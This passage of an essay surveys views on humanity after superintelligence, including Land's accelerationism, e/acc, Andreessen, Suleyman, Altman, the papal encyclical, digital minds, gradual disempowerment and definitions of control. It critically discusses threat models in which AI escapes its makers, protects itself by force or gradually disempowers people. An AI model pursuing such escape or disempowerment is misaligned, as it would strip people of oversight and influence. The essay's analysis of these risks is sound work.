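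Lê could answer that this intelligence is hardly flattering to us, since it discards us. But people can learn humility without dying out, as they did when Copernicus showed that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe.

### Forecast, advice or applause

Land predicts the end of humanity. It is less clear whether he also recommends it, because advice makes little sense if nobody can affect the outcome. Palladium reports that Land's answer to the question of what people should do is to shrug or to cheer the process on.

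Throughout his work, Land predicts this outcome and welcomes it, and in his later work he sometimes recommends it as well. e-flux quotes his description of 1990s dance music as "impending human extinction becoming accessible as a dance-floor". In the 2017 essay he writes that the process "is not to be critiqued" and that the only way forward is "further in". He recommends the outcome in the blog essays, where Gandhi can choose whether to take the pill and Land plainly thinks that he should.

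Land's recommendation conflicts with his own Darwinism. Palladium argues that life advances through agents who look after their own interests, and that people who devote themselves to a vast collective project tend to lose to people who don't. By Land's standard of survival, a young man who gives up having a family to speed up the arrival of machine intelligence is a failure. Land might reply that passing on the young man's genes was never the goal, but he would then be judging success by something other than who survives.

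### Verdon and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, when two anonymous users called Beff Jezos and Bayeslord coined the name. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a company to build AI chips. Verdon wants AI to develop as fast as possible without central control, and he argues for this from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy:

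1. The total disorder, or entropy, of the universe increases as concentrated energy spreads out and turns into waste heat.
2. When energy flows steadily through matter, as sunlight flows through the Earth's surface, the matter tends to form structures that are good at capturing the energy and dissipating it.
3. Life is such a structure. Intelligence makes it better at the task, because a creature that can predict its surroundings finds more energy.
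4. Markets continue the process on a larger scale by sending resources to whatever grows.
5. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations that use more energy.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed up, whether the intelligence that results is biological or not.

The second step comes from the physicist Jeremy England. In 2013 he calculated the least entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself. If *g* is the rate at which it makes copies and *δ* is the rate at which a copy falls back into its ingredients, the minimum for each copy is *k* ln(*g*/*δ*), where *k* is a constant of physics and ln is the natural logarithm. A molecule that makes a million copies for every one that falls back must produce at least 13.8*k* each time. The result follows from standard physics, but it only sets the minimum entropy that fast, durable copying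 must produce and doesn't show that such copying will happen.

England later proposed that matter under a steady flow of energy often drifts into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well. He and his colleagues found such behaviour in computer simulations of chemical mixtures. Whether it had much to do with the origin of life is an open question. In 2014 the Harvard biophysicist Eugene Shakhnovich called the ideas interesting but extremely speculative, and extending them from molecules to stock markets is even more speculative.

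Even if England is entirely right, dissipating energy has little to do with intelligence. The Sun, which has no intelligence, gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. Verdon can reply that he cares about energy that builds something, not about heat as such. But he then has to say which things are worth building, and he can't derive that from how the universe behaves. As with Sutton's history of the universe, a tendency of nature doesn't create a duty.

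Verdon's more promising answer is that a culture must grow to last. On this view, cultures that refuse to grow will give way to cultures that do, so people who want their values to survive should pursue faster growth, even though physics doesn't oblige them to. This is reasonable practical advice in some cases, but it no longer has much to do with thermodynamics, and it applies less generally than it seems to. The Amish use far less energy than their neighbours, yet their numbers double about every twenty years, while many of the richest countries have too few births to replace their people.

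Like Land, Verdon is indifferent to whether biological life carries intelligence forward. But Land calls the process "inherently nihilistic", with no meaning beyond its own growth, while Verdon sees in it a direction people ought to follow and a future they can look forward to. Palladium argues that most of e/acc is less clear-minded than Land, and that it treats superhuman AI as a symbol of optimism without asking whether anyone would survive it.

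### Andreessen's servant

The investor and Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen asks that question and answers it optimistically. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and reverses its meaning. Andreessen writes that the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and Aeon quotes him as saying that it "serves us".

This is largely right as an account of the past two centuries. A firm earns money by selling people something they want, so even a greedy baker has to bake decent bread. But the baker serves his customers because they can pay. Palladium lists three roles that people still have in Land's economy: workers, owners who decide how to use the surplus, and customers. Andreessen's machine serves people as long as they remain owners or customers.

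If machines do all the work and people's share of total income falls from 100 to 1 per cent, but the economy grows a thousandfold, human income is still ten times what it was before. Andreessen could fairly say that the machines serve people in that case. But this outcome depends on somebody enforcing people's claims to their 1 per cent against machines that produce everything and might have other uses for it. Andreessen's claim is therefore as much about institutions as about technology, and the technology doesn't guarantee that it will hold.

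Critics of Land use the same dependence to argue that if machines take everyone's wages, nobody will be able to buy what the machines make, and the process will stop. This objection would hold in an economy that made only consumer goods, such as bread and shoes. But a mine can sell ore to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine and to the power station, without any human buying anything. John von Neumann, the first person known to have talked of a singularity, described this kind of economy in the 1930s. In his mathematical model, goods produce more goods, and people appear only as a process that consumes food and supplies labour. The equations still work if a machine replaces that process.

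Markets' dependence on law is a better objection. A company can own a mine because courts recognise companies and police remove trespassers. Governments created limited liability and patents, and could in principle abolish both or forbid machines to own anything. Land would expect capital to move to a country with looser rules, as it often does. But a factory is harder to move than a bank balance, and it would still need some government to protect it. If the machines protected themselves by force, they would no longer depend on human law, but they would also have stopped being a market and become something more like an army, which people have long understood they shouldn't lose control of.

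### Negarestani's complaint

Negarestani's December 2025 polemic is mostly about how Land argues. He charges Land with treating every objection as a symptom. If someone says the process is harmful, Land dismisses this as primate panic or as friction that slows the machine down, neither of which requires an answer. On Negarestani's reading, this lets Land treat whatever wins as right because it won, without having to defend anything.

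He also thinks Land misuses Darwin by confusing what survives with what selection favoured. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection favoured them for the pumping. Likewise, if the firms that survive are full of clever machines, competition may have favoured cleverness, or it may have favoured cheap electricity and political connections, and we can't tell which without investigating. Land often appeals to market prices, but Negarestani answers that "Price is a signal, not a reason." A high price for water in a drought shows that water is scarce, but it doesn't justify letting people who can't afford it go thirsty.

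Lê's defence, as Negarestani reports it, is that "only time will tell". On this view, human arguments are full of flattering ideas about ourselves, and a superior intelligence would filter them out better than any debate could. The defence has some force, since engineers are wrong if their bridge falls down, however well they argued for it. Negarestani replies that Lê offers "only time will tell" as a reason while claiming to have left reasons behind. Even if a bridge stands, that also doesn't settle whether the town wanted one there.

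Land's defenders could also say that a forecast can be correct even if the outcome it predicts would be unjustified. This is true, so although Negarestani has a strong case against Land's advice, such as telling Gandhi to take the pill, that case doesn't make the outcome Land forecasts any less likely. But Land's forecast needs evidence, like any other. If a missed date counts as poetry, a successful regulation as a temporary delay and a government rocket as capital in disguise, no observation could count against it.

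Negarestani compares thinking to designing a ship's steering gear, and doesn't claim that it can control the storm. He means building institutions that can notice and correct mistakes while the ship is moving. He asks that any power over people stay intelligible enough for someone to challenge it. Land would regard such institutions as one more thermostat. Stock exchanges' automatic trading halts are a small example of such a mechanism. They have worked so far, but the traders they stopped were not trying to outwit the people who wrote the rules.

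## Humans remaining after superintelligence

Many people who work on AI want humans to keep making the rules. In the futures they describe, nobody has to upload, merge with a machine or be replaced by a better successor, and people still live ordinary human lives a century after superintelligence arrives. The heads of AI companies mostly hope to achieve this by keeping AI as a tool. Pope Leo XIV wants to safeguard the human person, and some writers want humans to share the world with many other kinds of mind.

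### AI as a tool

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would always work for people. He wants specialised systems, each far better than any human in a field such as medicine or energy, with limits on what they may do on their own. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman repeated this priority in a September 2026 essay, quoted in Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*: "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control."

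His main example is a medical system that solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20 per cent at most, though they worked without the colleagues and textbooks they would normally consult. But the system relied on a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, whose work it organised, and the same model could have been given a quite different job. Such a tool stays narrow only as long as the rules about its use hold.

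Suleyman says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, and that containment would have to last for ever and work in every laboratory. He thinks specialised systems would be easier to contain, but grants that less safe designs may develop faster, so a company that accepts his limits could lose to one that doesn't.

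Sam Altman makes a similar promise but is building something less restricted. Around the start of May 2026, he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not create "entities to replace them", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. He expected people to find new and more fulfilling work, and thought that anyone who didn't want to work hard could still live very well. Later that month, he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would eliminate office jobs, as Small (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*. That is good news, but people still did many things better than machines at the time.

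In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reject a future in which machines do everything, because "it would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". They think a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". The first goal in the same plan is an AI system that increasingly automates AI research, and they think it may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. People would still set the direction of that research, but if they can no longer follow it, they may end up approving whatever the system recommends.

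In September, Altman declared OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity". According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he named two dangers: that humanity loses control of the future to AI, and that one person or company uses a powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He is right to worry about both, because a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed whoever controlled it could keep humans in charge and still leave almost every human powerless.

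Calling AI a tool also assumes that it has no experiences. Suleyman, in *¿Tiene Claude derechos?*, the Spanish version of a September 2026 essay, argues that AI systems feel nothing and that giving them rights would make them much harder to contain. He accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning because it trains its model Claude on a document that raises the possibility that Claude has moral status, and people then treat Claude's statements about itself as evidence for that possibility. The criticism is fair, but by the same reasoning, a model's denial of feelings would not be evidence if it had been trained to deny them. Nor does the difficulty of containing AI systems with rights show that no machine could deserve them. One LessWrong user, replying to a post of Suleyman's earlier essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, feared that his slogan "humans matter more than AI" would lead to the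 view that people can treat digital minds however they like.

### Protecting human nature

Someone could keep AI firmly under control and still use it to redesign people. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter setting out church teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*. Responding to the factory age, Leo XIII had defended workers' right to organise and to earn enough for a decent life, and condemned employers who used people as mere instruments for making money. By choosing the anniversary, Leo XIV placed his letter on AI in the same tradition, which resists any economy that values people only for what they produce.

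*Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, explains the church's reasoning. In its account, human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body and lives among other people, whereas AI only performs tasks. A person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and doesn't depend on skill or success, so a machine can outperform everyone at everything without taking away anybody's dignity. By this reasoning, the cleverest beings don't deserve the future just because they are clever.

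In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed a secular foundation for equal rights. He thought they depend on a shared human nature, a combination of reason, moral choice and emotion that he called Factor X. He feared that biotechnology could alter it and leave no basis for treating people as equals, so he wanted governments to regulate such technology. Critics reply that human nature includes cruelty as well as kindness, so a trait isn't worth keeping just because it is natural. Most societies have also decided that people should have equal rights even though their ability to reason already varies greatly.

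Protecting human nature doesn't settle who is in charge, either. On the imagined Earth of 2400, a planning system makes all the decisions, but nobody has altered people's bodies or brains. Defenders of human nature must either count self-government as part of it or be content with that Earth, in which case they care about less than Altman says he does.

### Many kinds of mind

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor doubts that there is a fixed human blueprint for engineers to perfect or conservatives to defend. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings arrive unfinished and have to make themselves. She also worries that, because today's AI learns from records of what people have already done, people who let it decide whom to hire or what to write may repeat their own past when they ought to be changing.

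A transhumanist might ask why humans, if they are unfinished, shouldn't complete themselves by moving to silicon. Vallor can answer that a choice may be bad even if it violates no fixed plan for humanity, just as a novelist working without an outline can still make bad choices. She also ties morality to a fragile and dependent form of life, which gives her a reason to be wary of changes that would end that dependence.

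In Vox, Sigal Samuel called for a new humanism as an answer to the successionists. Its supporters can want octopuses, people and perhaps conscious machines all to continue, while objecting if any of them tries to take everything. They don't have to prove that humans are the best of these, or share Williams's loyalty to one's own side, though they may feel it.

Sharing would still be difficult because digital minds could multiply very fast, a problem Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Suppose an AI copies itself once a day, and every copy does the same. After 34 days there would be about 17 billion of them, roughly twice the number of people alive, and if each mind had one vote, they could outvote humans in every election. A mixed society would have to restrict either copying or voting, and either restriction would seem unfair to some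 people or digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that humans and digital minds could both do extremely well. If digital minds took 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans kept the rest, humans would have about ten million stars in the Milky Way alone. People would live in great comfort, though in the condition Chalmers called inferiority. Their comfort would last as long as the digital minds had some reason to leave them their share.

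### Losing influence without an attack

People usually imagine losing such a share in a war. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described a quieter way in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which nobody attacks and each AI may do exactly what its owner asks. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and complaining.
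2. They also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread in.
3. AI will become a cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles. Organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't.
4. Once institutions no longer need people, deliberate steering gets weaker too. A strike achieves nothing if the factory runs without the strikers, and people without wages have little to spend.
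5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that earn their money from AI can pay for friendlier laws, for example, and a culture that machines produce can make those laws seem natural.
6. In the end people may be unable to regain their influence, or even to secure the things they need to live.

Changes in tax revenue could lead governments to neglect people without anyone wishing them harm. Rich countries raise about half of their revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from wages. If machines do the work, governments will have to replace that money, most likely by taxing the companies that own the machines. Suppose a finance minister then has to choose between a new hospital and a power station for a data centre. She may prefer the hospital, but she has a financial reason to choose the power station because the government now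 depends on taxes from the data centre's owner rather than from the patients.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less need to please taxpayers, and political scientists have found that such governments tend to be less democratic. Norway, the usual exception, was already firmly democratic when it found oil in 1969, which suggests that good institutions can last even when a government needs its taxpayers less. But most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs taxpayers at all.

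Another objection is that societies already look after many people they don't need. Pensioners in rich countries produce very little, yet they receive generous support. But they also vote, and they have working children who love them and expect to grow old themselves. Once machines do all the work, all humans will be in the position of pensioners, and the machines need not have any family ties to them. The comparison gives some hope if the machines, or their owners, care about people somewhat as children care about their parents.

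The argument doesn't establish how bad the result would be. Humans might lose influence only relative to machines, as a shopkeeper does when a much bigger shop opens but her own takings still rise. Or they might lose it absolutely, until they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted from the paper in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). The first four steps seem likely if machines become better and cheaper at almost everything. The last is much less certain, because people would have years to see the trouble coming and would start with nearly all the power.

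### Ownership, delegates and delay

Humans could use their power to make sure they own the machines. They could then live off robots without working, as landlords live off rent. But most people own very little. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of humanity has about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, so ownership would protect them only if somebody first gave them a share of the machines.

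Governments could do that through public funds. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because the state was short of money. Alaskans lost that money even though they could vote and most of them had jobs. A formula in state law gave the full amount, yet the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the governor could cut it. As with Andreessen's servant economy, people's share is only as safe as their power to defend it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that power to fade. Defenders of ownership can fairly answer that property has survived enormous changes before, and that machines that own property might want courts to keep protecting everyone's.

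Another proposal is to give each person an AI that represents them. Altman and Pachocki want everyone on Earth to have a "personal AGI" and think that spreading power widely makes societies more resilient. Such an assistant could help democracy a lot, because much of the power that organised interests have over the public comes from people not having time to read. It could read 4,000 pages of planning documents, tell a tenant about the one paragraph that would make her lose her home, and find 10,000 others in the same position before the planning meeting.

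Suppose an AI assistant makes 2,000 decisions a day for a person who spends half an hour checking them, at one a minute. She sees 30, or 1.5 per cent, and the assistant probably chose which. If she checks more, she falls behind neighbours who let their assistants act unchecked. Even a completely loyal assistant could bargain only with what she has to offer, just as a brilliant lawyer gets a smaller settlement for a worker whose employer can easily replace her than for one whose employer needs her.

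The remaining proposal is to slow down. In June, Altman and Pachocki argued for an international organisation that could help the world slow the most advanced AI development when necessary. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the laboratories to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. This goes further than Altman's position in September, when he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.

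Limits of that kind would help against a machine that escapes its makers, but much less against gradual disempowerment, because a machine no cleverer than an ordinary accountant can replace every accountant if it is cheap enough. The safeguards that laboratories usually have in mind would also help little, because they test whether AI does what its owners want, and in Kulveit's scenario it does. Delay would still be useful if governments used the time to give people shares, courts and assistants they could rely on. Each proposal makes up for some weakness in another, so people would probably need all of them, and would have to put them in place while institutions still depend on human labour.

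### Choosing goals

It is hard to say whether people have kept control without defining control, and Chin and colleagues complain that most writers on the subject never define it. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and then reliably achieve them. A man who resolves that the sun will rise tomorrow controls nothing, because it would have risen anyway. Power over things isn't enough either, since a farmer with a splendid harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook.

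On this account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of a large undertaking must also work toward roughly the same goals. Control can fail at any of these points. It also comes in levels, so a town could lose control of its bus timetable but keep control of its laws.

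On this definition, humans can be in control without commanding AI directly, much as a patient can get the operation she wants without guiding the surgeon's hand. They can also lose control without AI gaining any. If automated trading, news and courts interact in ways nobody can follow, people may be unable to get what they want even though no machine has goals of its own. Chin and colleagues think AI far below superintelligence could cause such losses, and that some have been possible for a long time. Control succession, in which AI makes the decisions, is therefore only one way people could stop making them.

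The requirement about goals is relevant to the role Altman and Pachocki give people. Suppose a city's AI planner offers three designs for the old harbour and lets the citizens vote. They choose the one with a swimming pool, and the planner builds it perfectly. The citizens have made a decision, but only among options the planner selected. They would have much more control if they could propose a fish market that no adviser had thought of, have it built, and replace it ten years later if they came to dislike it.

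Another difficulty is that humanity has no single mind to set goals with. Chin and colleagues count a group's failure to choose together as a way of losing control, and Sutton gave this lack of unity as one of his reasons for expecting succession. But people have never agreed on one purpose for the species, and it isn't obvious that they should. They may need to agree only on a few limits, such as not killing one another, and on ways of changing the rules.

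The definition also has the awkward consequence that people can gain control by wanting less. Suppose that AI companions gradually teach people to want only what the machines can easily supply, such as good food and pleasant conversation. These people would nearly always achieve their goals, so by the bare definition they would be more in control than we are. Chin and colleagues count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure, but then someone has to decide which goals are productive. How people came by their goals seems to matter too. A hermit who gives up ambition after long reflection still governs his own life, but that is harder to say of a man whose AI assistant gradually talked him out of his ambition.

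### What people would live for

Even if people remain safe, rich and in control, they might have nothing to do that matters. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines take all the jobs, and people fill their days with hobbies, sport, shopping and children. In deep redundancy, much of that loses its point as well. Exercise seems pointless if a pill keeps you fit, and so does shopping if a machine knows your taste better than you do. A parent might learn that a robot would comfort the baby more skilfully.

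Altman's X post deals only with the shallow kind, since it promises that people will find better work or live well without it. Bostrom thinks that even deep redundancy leaves a good deal, which he arranges like rings of defence:

- pleasure, which needs no justification beyond itself;
- the quality of experience, such as the appreciation of beauty or truth;
- activities worth doing for their own sake;
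- artificial purposes, which people adopt in order to have something to strive for;
- ties to other people and to traditions, which may call for a person's own effort.

A game gives its players an artificial purpose. A machine could put a golfer's ball in the hole at once, but she wants to get it there with a club and by her own skill, which she can't delegate. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and he imagined that people in utopia would do little else. Chess provides some evidence that he was right about what people can enjoy. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and about 25 years later one chess website had more than 100 million members.

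Some pursuits are harder to turn into games. A woman who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for her brother's disease does not want to do medical research for fun when the answer is already known. When the machine finds the cure, she will be delighted for her brother, but she may also feel that her own life has lost its direction. Both reactions make sense. The aim of her work was always to make it unnecessary, and few people would keep the disease to restore her sense of purpose.

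Bostrom distinguishes natural purposes from artificial ones, which people invent for the sake of having a purpose. Some natural purposes would survive because they require a particular person to act. If a son promised his dying father to finish the family's boat with his own hands, a robot can build a better boat but can't keep the promise. Friends can give each other such purposes too, since one may want a song the other wrote, not just a good song. A parent has such a purpose if her child wants her rather than the best available carer. These purposes are smaller than curing diseases, but they already fill most people's lives.

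In the technically perfect world that Bostrom imagines, people could also edit their own minds, and anyone who felt bored or useless could take a drug to remove the feeling. People who think that only feelings matter will say that a man who does nothing isn't missing anything if he feels fulfilled. Most others will want to know what fulfills him, and they will think the natural purposes are worth protecting even when a drug would feel just as good.

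Governing themselves could be one of these purposes for people who remain in control. If a town lets a machine choose its laws because the machine chooses better, the laws may improve, but the people no longer govern themselves, and a machine cannot do that for them. Altman and Pachocki's idea of deciding what is worth doing would then give people a purpose as well as a safeguard. That purpose might not be enough for everyone. About a third of eligible voters did not vote in the 2020 American presidential election, even though turnout was the highest in more than a century.
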